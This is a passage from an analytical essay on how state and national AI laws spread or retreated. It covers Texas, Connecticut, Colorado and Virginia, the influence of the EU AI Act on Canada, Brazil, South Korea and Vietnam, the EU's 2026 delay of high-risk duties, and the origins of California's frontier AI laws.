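Capriglione told IAPP in *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that Colorado's law regulates high-risk uses of AI, while the Texas law is designed to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. He said he had wanted to avoid an excessive burden on business and that "we were listening to industry".

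Robert Brown of the law firm Latham & Watkins suggested to IAPP that Texas might have weakened the bill partly to placate Congress, which was considering a ban on state AI laws. Capriglione replied that most of the work on the bill came before the proposed ban. The dates support him, because the major cuts were already in the March bill and the House of Representatives took up the ban in May.

### Connecticut

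Connecticut Senator James Maroney's SB 2 failed in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. One of Lamont's main concerns was that the bill would hinder businesses pursuing AI, Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025, Maroney introduced another SB 2, which again included impact assessments and a duty to prevent discrimination.

He gave up on those duties in a single day in May. That morning he announced a version that would protect companies from punitive damages if they followed recognized AI standards. By the time the Senate voted late that night, he had removed the discrimination sections. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) lists the other cuts, including all the duties of developers and the requirement to mark AI-generated content. Companies using AI for important decisions would still have had to notify people, explain bad outcomes and offer an appeal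 with human review.

Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he hadn't built a bigger coalition. He still thought the state needed to prevent AI discrimination, and cited a University of Washington study in which résumé-screening tools favoured white-sounding and male names. The study was evidence of bias, but it couldn't show whether impact assessments would fix it. Maroney gave a political reason for removing the assessments from the bill. Even the reduced bill never got a House vote, because Lamont still didn't support it.

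The third attempt, SB 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 on April 21, 2026, and the House 131 to 17 on May 1, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026). Maroney had added two of Lamont's priorities, protections for young people on social media and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Lamont signed the bill in late May.

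The new law covers many subjects, including chatbots and the safety of frontier models, but its rules on automated decisions are much narrower than SB 2's, covering employment rather than the whole range of important decisions about people. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the law also doesn't require risk assessments or use the concept of algorithmic discrimination. Employers must give applicants and workers detailed notices, and can't escape liability for unlawful discrimination by blaming an AI system, according to *Connecticut* (Djuric, 2026).

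Some duties began on October 1, 2026. One requires employers that notify the state of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI or another technological change was the cause (Scace, 2026, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*). Colorado's 2024 law had no similar requirement. The rules on AI companions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the rules on hiring software, the part closest to Maroney's original aim, take effect on October 1, 2027.

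### Did Colorado's rewrite spread?

Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a move among states from bias audits towards disclosure, "pushed along" by Colorado's rewrite, and names Connecticut's SB 5 as a similar measure. But Connecticut's House gave SB 5 its final approval on May 1, the day Colorado legislators introduced their replacement bill, so Connecticut's legislators couldn't have been following Colorado's new law. They may have known what Colorado's task force was discussing.

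Maroney had also moved from prevention to disclosure a year earlier, before Colorado did. If one state influenced the other, Colorado's negotiators are at least as likely to have followed Connecticut as the other way around. Both states could also have arrived at disclosure independently, since it remained after business had defeated the other duties.

No bill modelled on Colorado's rewritten law seems to have appeared in another state in 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed that law in mid-May, when many legislatures had finished or nearly finished their sessions, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test.

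### What could legislators learn from Colorado?

In the spring of 2025, legislators in other states could see that Colorado's governor had issued a hostile signing statement and wanted the law revised, and that industry had many objections. The law had not yet been postponed or repealed. Legislators in 2026 knew about the postponement, but they still had no information on whether the law reduced discrimination.

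People in other states did cite Colorado. In its testimony against Connecticut's 2025 bill, R Street called Colorado's law a "cautionary tale" about cost and complexity. It cited a letter in which small developers had predicted, before Colorado's law passed, that the law would severely stifle innovation. A Republican in the Connecticut debate said the Colorado and California laws were having trouble getting started, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. That remark was closer to a lesson from experience, though it concerned the politics of the laws rather than their effects.

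Connecticut officials more often talked about how few states had acted. The news site CT Mirror reported that Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's economic development commissioner, asked why Connecticut should be the second state, after Colorado, to set such rules, and that House Speaker Matthew Ritter said "Colorado's not enough". Lamont feared that Connecticut's rules would be stricter and broader than most. After the bill failed, Ritter and the Senate's Republican leader both said the state shouldn't go first (Krechevsky, 2025).

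These officials considered what other states had done, but their reasoning was closer to competition or emulation than to learning. Their objection would have been much weaker if ten states had adopted the law, even if nobody had measured its effects. This kind of reasoning makes popular laws spread quickly, but it can also stop an unpopular law after its first adoption.

Colorado's postponement told legislators little about whether the law would have worked, because companies had reason to fight it either way. Suppose a legislator thinks such a law is as likely to work well as badly. If a state would delay a bad law 80% of the time and a good one 60% of the time, then

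$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{delay})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{delay})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.6}=\frac43$$

In this invented example, the delay raises the chance that the law is bad from 50% to about 57%. The delay is much stronger evidence that a sponsor who introduces a similar bill will face a long fight.

A law can also have effects before it applies, because companies plan ahead. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece reposted by the Colorado Chamber, cites a report in which the chamber's foundation says the law helped start an exodus of technology companies. The piece also gives an estimate that the law put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's economic output at risk. If companies did leave because of the law, other states could learn from that, but they would need to compare Colorado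 with similar states over the same period, since technology companies move for many reasons. The jobs and output figures are forecasts, and the piece appeared too late to influence the decisions of 2025.

### Can a state learn by doing nothing?

A state that passes nothing may have learned from another state's experience, or it may have been afraid, uninterested or short of time.

Virginia's 2026 session shows how hard it is to tell what a state took from Colorado. Democrats now controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, and Maldonado had planned to bring back HB 2094 for health care only. She told Fisher Phillips (*Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare and Beyond*, 2025) that the federal threats had forced legislators to change their approach, and that industry had too few people with the skills to audit AI systems. The second point is a practical lesson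 about whether a policy can work, but she didn't credit it to another state.

Most of Virginia's AI bills that year failed or were put off until 2027. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chaired the committee that stopped many of them, told VPM News that "it's not always the greatest thing to be first" and that new policies sometimes need time to settle (*Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027*, 2026). Hayes may have wanted to study other states' results, but he also required that no bill endanger federal broadband money, which President Trump's December 2025 order threatened to withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. More than $800 million was at stake, according to Cardinal News (*AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly*, 2026).

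Senator Saddam Salim, whose bill on AI in health insurance was among those postponed, told Cardinal News that Virginia legislators usually look at other states to "replicate what's good and take out what's bad". He thought some colleagues were using the executive order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. But in February he had told VPM News that concerns about the money were real. Federal pressure is the better-documented reason for the delay, and waiting for evidence may have been a secondary reason.

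Waiting can help legislators only if another state goes first and keeps its law long enough to produce results. Colorado was supposed to be that state, but it repealed its law, leaving legislators who had waited with nothing to observe. When each of them holds back, the others also have less to learn from.

Researchers who study only enacted laws would miss most of this. Their data would include Colorado's 2024 act but omit Virginia's HB 2094, which passed both chambers, and the two failed versions of SB 2. They would probably conclude that Colorado had little influence on other states. They could also overstate its influence on Texas. IAPP counts the Texas act as the fourth cross-sectoral state AI law, after those in California, Colorado and Utah, so a database might record Texas as a follower of Colorado even though the Texas legislature rejected Colorado's main duties.

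Adding the failed bills would help, but a researcher would still have to separate states that considered the policy and rejected it from those that never discussed it or were still considering it. New York's broad bill on high-risk systems, for example, was still pending in February 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Virginia, Texas and Connecticut are unusually well documented because their bills got so far, while many other bills died in committee, where nobody had to give a reason.

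### The same opponents

The retreat may have spread through lobbying rather than through lessons from Colorado's experience. Richards (2024), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote on June 10, 2024, that Polis's signing statement sounded like "a cautionary tale for other states". Polis had signed the law less than a month earlier, and Colorado had not yet delayed it. R Street used the same phrase in Connecticut the following year, so opponents were presenting Colorado as a failure before its law took effect.

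The same organizations then worked in several states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin on February 19, 2025, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and that HB 2094 would hurt small businesses. R Street sent its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025) the next day. On February 28, ALEC's advocacy arm, ALEC Action (2025), made much the same two arguments and reminded him that Connecticut had rejected a similar bill. Youngkin used both arguments in his veto message less than a month later.

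Lamont, a Democrat, also argued that existing discrimination laws already covered AI. That argument is easy to think of without help, and it may be right, so its use in two states doesn't prove that a lobbyist supplied it. Youngkin, a pro-business governor, might have vetoed the bill even if nobody had written to him. The evidence that lobbying mattered is stronger in Texas, where the sponsor said he had listened to industry and the cuts followed its objections. In Colorado, the original law's sponsor blamed "massive amounts of money" for its defeat, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), though a defeated sponsor has his own reasons to say so.

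The states ended up with different laws, which suggests that opponents did not also supply a common replacement text. Virginia enacted nothing, although ALEC Action had offered Youngkin its model bill. Texas banned intentional discrimination, while Connecticut chose notices for workers. Texas and Connecticut did both adopt a sandbox similar to Utah's, and ALEC also based its model bill on Utah's law. ALEC Action recommended Utah's approach to Youngkin without citing any results from it.

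There is good evidence of shared arguments, but much less of shared text. Researchers could test the lobbying explanation more directly with the methods they already use to compare bills. The Connecticut General Assembly (2025) published a summary of testimony on SB 2, and several of the letters to Youngkin are public. Comparing these with veto messages, amendments and testimony in other states would show how much the opposition also relied on a template.

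## How far did the EU AI Act shape later bills?

Colorado's 2024 law drew some of its text from Europe. It didn't treat software as "high-risk" if the software only performed a "narrow procedural task" or detected "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without displacing human judgment. The EU AI Act has two exceptions in almost the same words. EU negotiators settled theirs in late 2023, a few months before legislators introduced the Colorado bill. Whoever drafted Colorado's exceptions almost certainly had the European text, or another bill based on it.

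Virginia's HB 2094 seems to have followed the EU even more closely. It listed four such exceptions, as the EU Act does. Colorado's law has only two, so Virginia's drafters can't have taken all four from it.

Colorado and Virginia voted before any company had to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, so neither state could have learned whether those duties worked.

### What the EU Act requires

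The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) describes four levels of risk. The original Act bans eight practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems but attaches most of its duties to them. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear that they are AI. The Act leaves the rest unregulated.

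Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must already check, such as a medical device. So can one used in any of eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and border control.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has fewer duties, one of which is to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone.

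A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and they have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Foreign legislators who based a bill on the 2021 text therefore couldn't have copied the chapter from it.

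### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes the two routes in Bradford's account. In the de facto route, companies apply the EU's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. In the de jure route, other governments adopt similar laws.

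The de facto route depends partly on what Bradford calls inelasticity and non-divisibility. A market is inelastic if companies can't escape its rules by moving elsewhere, as is usually the case with rules that protect local customers. A product is non-divisible if making a separate European version would cost too much. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model has good reason to sell the same one everywhere. But a company that sells hiring software can show explanations to applicants in France and switch them off in Ohio.

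Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes policy diffusion from the Act's extraterritorial reach. An American company that obeys the Act because it sells in Germany is only following the law of a place where it does business. Diffusion requires another government to respond to the Act.

Even the de jure route does not explain why a government adopts a European rule, since any of the four mechanisms of diffusion could lead it to do so. Data privacy is the usual example of the Brussels effect. According to Crum, countries matched the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, partly so that data could keep flowing to and from Europe. That motive is mainly competition for business, whatever the countries thought of the rules.

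In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung) forecast that both routes were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules. It also expected the EU to have more influence than either the United States or China. The first forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a single borrowed definition could count as a "part". But it was reasonable to expect partial influence, since later laws took parts of the Act and left the rest.

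Other scholars were more doubtful. Crum reports that Engler expected many companies to separate their European operations or find ways around the rules. Pagallo thought the Act too ambiguous to be a good template and likely to fall behind the technology. Gikay predicted that it would drive innovation out of Europe. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, considers the Act an important development with limited reach as a global standard.

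Almada and Radu argue in *The Brussels side-effect* (2024) that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety, so its global success could spread a poor way of protecting rights. A manufacturer can test whether a lift stops when its cable fails, but hiring software is much harder to certify as fair in advance. It could pass its technical checks and still help an employer discriminate, because its fairness depends on the employer, the applicants and how managers use the scores.

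Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It holds that governments facing the same uncertain problem try different policies, watch one another's results and copy selectively. The EU can supply ideas without setting the world's rules, and it may learn from others too. The theory is close to the argument that American states serve as laboratories for policy. It fits the selective borrowing in later AI laws, but so far governments have copied without having results to judge by.

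### What later texts took and left out

The dates rule out some kinds of copying. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the EU reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. Canada and Brazil published their bills before that agreement, so they could draw only on the proposal and on positions the EU was still negotiating. Colorado's governor signed the state's law four days before the Council's final vote. South Korea's first comprehensive bill dates from 2021, but its legislature passed the final act after the Council's final approval.

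| Law or bill | What resembles the EU Act | What differs | Sources and drafting | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems; risk assessment and mitigation | Left the definition of high-impact to later regulations; no rules for general-purpose models at first | Government cited the EU proposal, OECD principles and an American risk framework | Lapsed in January 2025 |
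| Brazil, Bill 2338, May 2023 | Bans on excessive-risk systems; extra duties for high-risk ones | More rights for affected people; Senate text adds copyright rules and weakens some high-risk duties | Commission of jurists that surveyed other countries' rules | Senate approval in December 2024; before the lower house in 2025 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205, April 2024 | "High-risk" systems; exceptions for routine tasks; separate duties for those who build and use AI | No list of bans or approval before sale; duty to prevent discrimination; rights to correct data and appeal | Multistate group of legislators | Repealed in May 2026 without taking effect |
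| South Korea, AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses; human oversight, records and AI labels | No bans or compulsory outside checks; different division of roles; small fines | Legislators merged about 20 bills | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, December 2025 | Risk levels; separate duties for providers and deployers; conformity checks for high-risk systems | High, medium and low risk levels, with prohibited acts listed separately | Drafted by the science and technology ministry | In force since 1 March 2026; existing systems have until 2027 |

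Canada's government was unusually open about drawing on the EU Act. In November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed changes to Canada's AI bill that would list the high-impact uses and add rules for general-purpose systems. He gave alignment with the EU Act as one reason, although the EU hadn't yet agreed on its final text. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended.

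Brazil's AI bill took more of its structure from the EU AI Act than Canada's first text did. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that the bill divided AI into excessive, high and lower risk, and that industry pressure had weakened some of its high-risk rules by mid-2025. Some European ideas were already part of Brazilian law, because the GDPR had inspired Brazil's privacy law.

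South Korea's act resembles the EU's in outline but is much lighter. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, Andrews sees "some influence" from the EU in the act's risk classes, human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. For high-impact uses such as hiring, lending, health care and energy, companies must manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible and record what they have done.

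Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the act encourages companies to assess the effects on people's rights but doesn't require it. Government agencies are to favour assessed products when they buy AI. This might give a company that sells to the state a good reason to do an assessment, but it doesn't help a job applicant whose employer uses an unassessed tool.

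The largest fine under Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $21,000. Under the EU Act, fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A large company could treat the Korean fine as a minor expense.

Similar labels can also refer to different rules. Korea distinguishes businesses that develop AI from those that offer products or services using it. The Future of Privacy Forum says this effectively separates developers from deployers, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the categories don't match the EU's. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's model and sells it under its own name. The EU would treat the company as the tool's provider and give it most of the duties. In Korea, the company could fall in the second category because it offers a product that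 uses someone else's AI.

Korea also seems to have drawn on more than one source for its rules on the most powerful models. The government set its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

### The OECD definition

Several of these laws define AI in similar words because their definitions have a common source. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. In the revised version, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments".

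The final EU Act and Colorado's 2024 law define AI in nearly the same words, but Colorado's drafters could have taken their definition from the OECD, so it isn't evidence that they copied the EU. The exceptions for routine tasks in both laws are much better evidence, because the OECD definition doesn't contain them.

Korea's definition of an AI system seems closer to the OECD's than to the EU's. In the Future of Privacy Forum's translation, an AI system produces "predictions, recommendations and decisions" for "a given goal". The OECD's 2019 definition lists the same three outputs in the same order and also refers to a given set of objectives. The EU's proposal and its final Act both add "content" to the list. But Korea's definition also mentions inference and adaptability, which the OECD added in 2023, so the drafters may have combined the OECD's two versions. The translation may not match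 the exact wording of the Korean text, but it is unlikely to have dropped a whole item from the list.

The word "deployer" is also weak evidence that American bills borrowed from the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "user", and the European Parliament changed this to "deployer" in its June 2023 position. A California bill on automated decisions had already used "deployer" at the start of that year, so American drafters didn't need to get the term from the EU.

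Part of Colorado's AI law may derive from the GDPR, which is older than the EU AI Act. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, points out that many state privacy laws regulate automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters in language similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. That article gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Colorado's privacy law was one of these, and its 2024 AI law covered much the same decisions. So Europe may have influenced Colorado twice, through the AI Act and through a privacy rule that American states had adopted earlier. Europe at least had a few years of experience with the privacy rule, but it is unclear whether Colorado's drafters looked at that experience.

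### Why would a government follow Brussels?

Access to the European market explains less about the AI Act's influence abroad than about the influence of EU privacy law. The EU can declare another country's privacy law adequate, which lets companies send personal data there more easily. The AI Act has no similar process for foreign AI laws. A Korean company that sells high-risk AI in Europe has to meet the EU's requirements whatever Korean law requires. Korea could still save the company some work by matching those requirements, but the different categories and lighter checks in Korea's law would reduce that benefit.

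Norway is the clearest exception because it is incorporating the EU Act into its own law, according to CEPA. But the treaty that lets Norway take part in the EU's single market requires it to adopt many of the market's rules, so this shows little about its opinion of the AI Act. Switzerland, which isn't party to that treaty, has chosen targeted changes to existing laws while trying to remain compatible with the EU.

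Prestige is a plausible motive for borrowing from the EU Act, but it is hard to prove. The Council of the EU called the Act the first of its kind and said it could "set a global standard". A government that wants to look like a serious regulator might adopt the Act's vocabulary. But Korean officials seem to have cared more about leading than following. Asia News Network's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* quotes Lim Mun-yeong, a senior official on the country's AI strategy council, as saying that delaying indefinitely would "only undermine Korea's competitiveness". Korea's act also funds data centres, training data and help for start-ups, which suggests that its supporters wanted an industrial policy as much as a version of the EU's law.

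The EU has also promoted its approach. Almada and Radu describe its efforts to shape the Council of Europe's AI convention along the lines of the Act. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and includes many non-EU countries, so its treaty can spread EU ideas to governments that would never adopt the Act itself. This is good evidence that the EU promoted its approach, but it doesn't show that the promotion caused any of the five texts in the table.

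Some of the shared language probably came from experts who work across borders. Brazil assigned its first draft to a commission of jurists, who looked at other countries' rules. In the United States, the multistate group behind Colorado's law worked with the Future of Privacy Forum, which also analyses European and Asian AI laws. Someone in the multistate group could easily have brought in the EU's exceptions, but no public account identifies anyone who did.

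The five legislatures had almost no results from the Act to study when they voted. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Only Vietnam's legislature voted after both dates, about four months after the second. None of the five could have known whether the high-risk rules reduced discrimination or accidents, because companies still don't have to follow them.

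Legislators could also have learned from the Commission's cost estimates, the definitions that caused trouble in negotiations, companies' objections, and Europe's decades of experience with product safety. Korea left out the EU's bans, compulsory outside checks and large fines. Its legislators may have looked at the EU's debate and preferred a lighter law, or they may simply have wanted to protect Korean companies.

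Most governments took little from the Act. CEPA found in 2025 that Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred existing laws or flexible guidance. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that it applies mainly within Japan and lacks the EU Act's reach abroad. Vietnam's later law, which uses risk tiers, somewhat weakens the argument that few countries copied the Act, but the Act is still far from a global standard.

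### The EU's own retreat

On 19 November 2025, before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties had begun, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package that changes several laws at once. The proposal would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months (Lewis Silkin, *The EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025).

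The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk duties.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
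|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU kept or tightened some rules. It banned AI tools that create images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also restored a duty, which the Commission had wanted to remove, to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, White & Case tells businesses that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work required. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gave itself more time.

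The EU had some evidence to support the delay. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications from European standards bodies. The Commission asked for these in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published only one. Without the standards, a company had to guess what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" would mean in practice.

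According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected, as did member states' slow progress in setting up their authorities and testing systems. This is learning in a limited sense, because the EU found out that it couldn't put the rules into practice on time but had no evidence about whether they would protect people.

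A smaller change is a better example of learning from a rule in force. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge. The amending law cites experience from businesses and data showing that the original duty created an extra burden, especially for smaller firms. This evidence is more about the duty's burden than its benefits, and nobody seems to have shown whether better-trained staff made fewer mistakes.

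Pressure also played a part. Mukherjee and Meijer's Reuters report, *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (2025), linked the proposal to pushback from large technology companies. Crum describes pressure from the Trump administration and from European companies and politicians before the Commission acted. In the press release republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council presented the final law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The missing standards explain why the EU needed a delay in 2026, but not the whole campaign to simplify its rules, which European leaders had started in 2024.

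### Did other governments retreat too?

South Korea softened its law before the EU formally proposed to delay its own. At a February 2025 meeting with the science minister, a participant asked for a two- or three-year grace period, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The argument was partly about Europe, since Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into practice and its companies would bear the burden first.

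On 9 September, ten weeks before the Commission's proposal, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that South Korea's government had refused to suspend the law but promised a grace period for fines. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* set that period at one year or more. The draft opened for public comment on 12 November, a week before the Commission acted.

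Korean officials may still have been watching Brussels, since the Commission was already considering a pause by August 2025 and Korean companies had reason to mention it. But the officials said they aimed to reduce the initial burden on businesses. They said only later that the grace period might last longer depending on "international standards and market conditions", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The EU's delay could be one such condition, although the officials didn't name it.

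The grace period removes much of the law's force for now. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry will generally defer investigations as well as fines in 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

After Korea loosened its AI rules, new bills proposed both further loosening and tighter controls. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI content. Another would let the government designate and control models that threaten national security.

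Two of the Korean bills would bring the country's AI act closer to the EU's. The first would put software that assigns work and manages employees on the act's high-impact list, and the EU's high-risk list already covers the management of workers. The second would require AI developers to mark content in a machine-readable form and service companies to label it for users, which is similar to how the EU divides these duties. The reported reasons for both bills are domestic, concerning workers' rights and companies' different roles, so legislators may have reached the EU's solutions independently. In November the government said it would also make other ministries' AI laws consistent with the act (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

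Colorado had postponed its law before the Commission made its November proposal, so the state's retreat wasn't simply a case of following Europe either. The proposal could still have encouraged the task force that negotiated the rewrite of Colorado's law.

Canada's bill lapsed and Brazil's Senate weakened its own bill before the European Commission proposed scaling back the AI Act. Vietnam passed its law three weeks after that proposal and still included risk levels and conformity checks.

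### A model and a warning

The EU Act could still have served as a warning before Brussels amended it, because opponents in other countries could point to its length, its fines and the cost of checks before sale. CEPA argues that the Act's complexity and upfront costs pushed governments towards lighter rules, while they kept the EU's language about "trustworthy AI". Korea's act fits this description well, since it has a version of the EU's high-risk category without the parts that companies feared most.

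A country could pass a lighter law than the EU's without having learned anything from Europe's experience. Britain and Japan already preferred flexible rules, and the United States had its own reasons to oppose the EU's approach. Many governments also hoped to attract AI companies, and the Act may have given them an opportunity, because strict rules in Europe could make their own countries more appealing. Such competition could lead to light laws even if European regulation worked perfectly.

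Legislatures can learn more from the EU's missing standards than from a general warning about "overregulation". If a legislature relies on outside bodies to write technical details, it should have those details ready before companies must comply, or give regulators another way to explain the requirements. Any government can check this against the EU's missed deadlines without first deciding whether high-risk AI needs strict rules. The EU's decision to postpone some high-risk duties is far too little evidence for another government to drop all of its own.

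Korea may produce evidence before the EU does. Its duties for high-impact AI began in January 2026, more than 22 months before the EU's duties for stand-alone systems begin. European officials could learn from Korean companies' risk plans, explanations and complaints, and this would be the kind of two-way exchange Crum describes. They will learn much less if Korea extends its grace period and doesn't investigate whether companies comply.

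## Why do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois look alike?

The three American frontier laws resemble one another much more closely than any foreign law resembles the EU AI Act. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists progress in "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits that AI could bring to New Yorkers. The phrase almost certainly comes from California, where it appears in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. SB 1047 also declares that California leads the world in AI thanks partly to its "remarkable public and private universities", and New York's text makes the same claim about New York.

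Some of the wording that states now share began in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

### Where California's law came from

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the law that California eventually enacted, SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

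When Newsom vetoed the bill, he wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm, but it didn't endorse any bill. Frontier laws had produced no results for the academics to study, so they looked for lessons in the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy.

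SB 53 combined parts of the vetoed bill, the experts' advice and things companies were already doing. The table shows the most likely source of each main provision.

| Provision of SB 53 | Likeliest source |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | SB 1047, which shares the number with President Biden's 2023 order |
| Published safety framework | SB 1047's safety protocol and companies' own frameworks |
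| Public report on each new model | Expert report and the "model cards" that companies already published |
| Incident reports from developers | SB 1047, with support from the expert report |
| Incident reports from the public | Expert report |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047, with support from the expert report |
| Plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute | SB 1047 |

The bill's supporters gave the expert report more credit than this. In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes, they wrote that SB 53 carried out four of the report's key recommendations. But three of the four had counterparts in SB 1047, so the report can't have been the only source for those three. It probably did more to determine which parts of the earlier bill survived, by giving the governor a respectable reason to sign them.

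SB 53 also required developers to publish safety frameworks, which the leading ones had done voluntarily since 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, asks for similar frameworks and incident reports. The Senate analysis mentions companies' voluntary commitments but not the Seoul summit or the EU code. The drafters may have used one or both, or they may have started from the documents that companies had published.

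### What SB 53 lost

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener came back with a narrower bill built around disclosure. He left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on unsafe releases and its new state board. This is a clear case of political learning, because he had seen what Newsom would veto. He couldn't have learned from the veto whether a release ban would make anyone safer.

SB 53 then lost more provisions in the legislature. An earlier version included yearly independent audits, according to a summary on the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final law does not. The supporters' letter describes a version that let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the final text, the state's technology department can only recommend such changes to the legislature.

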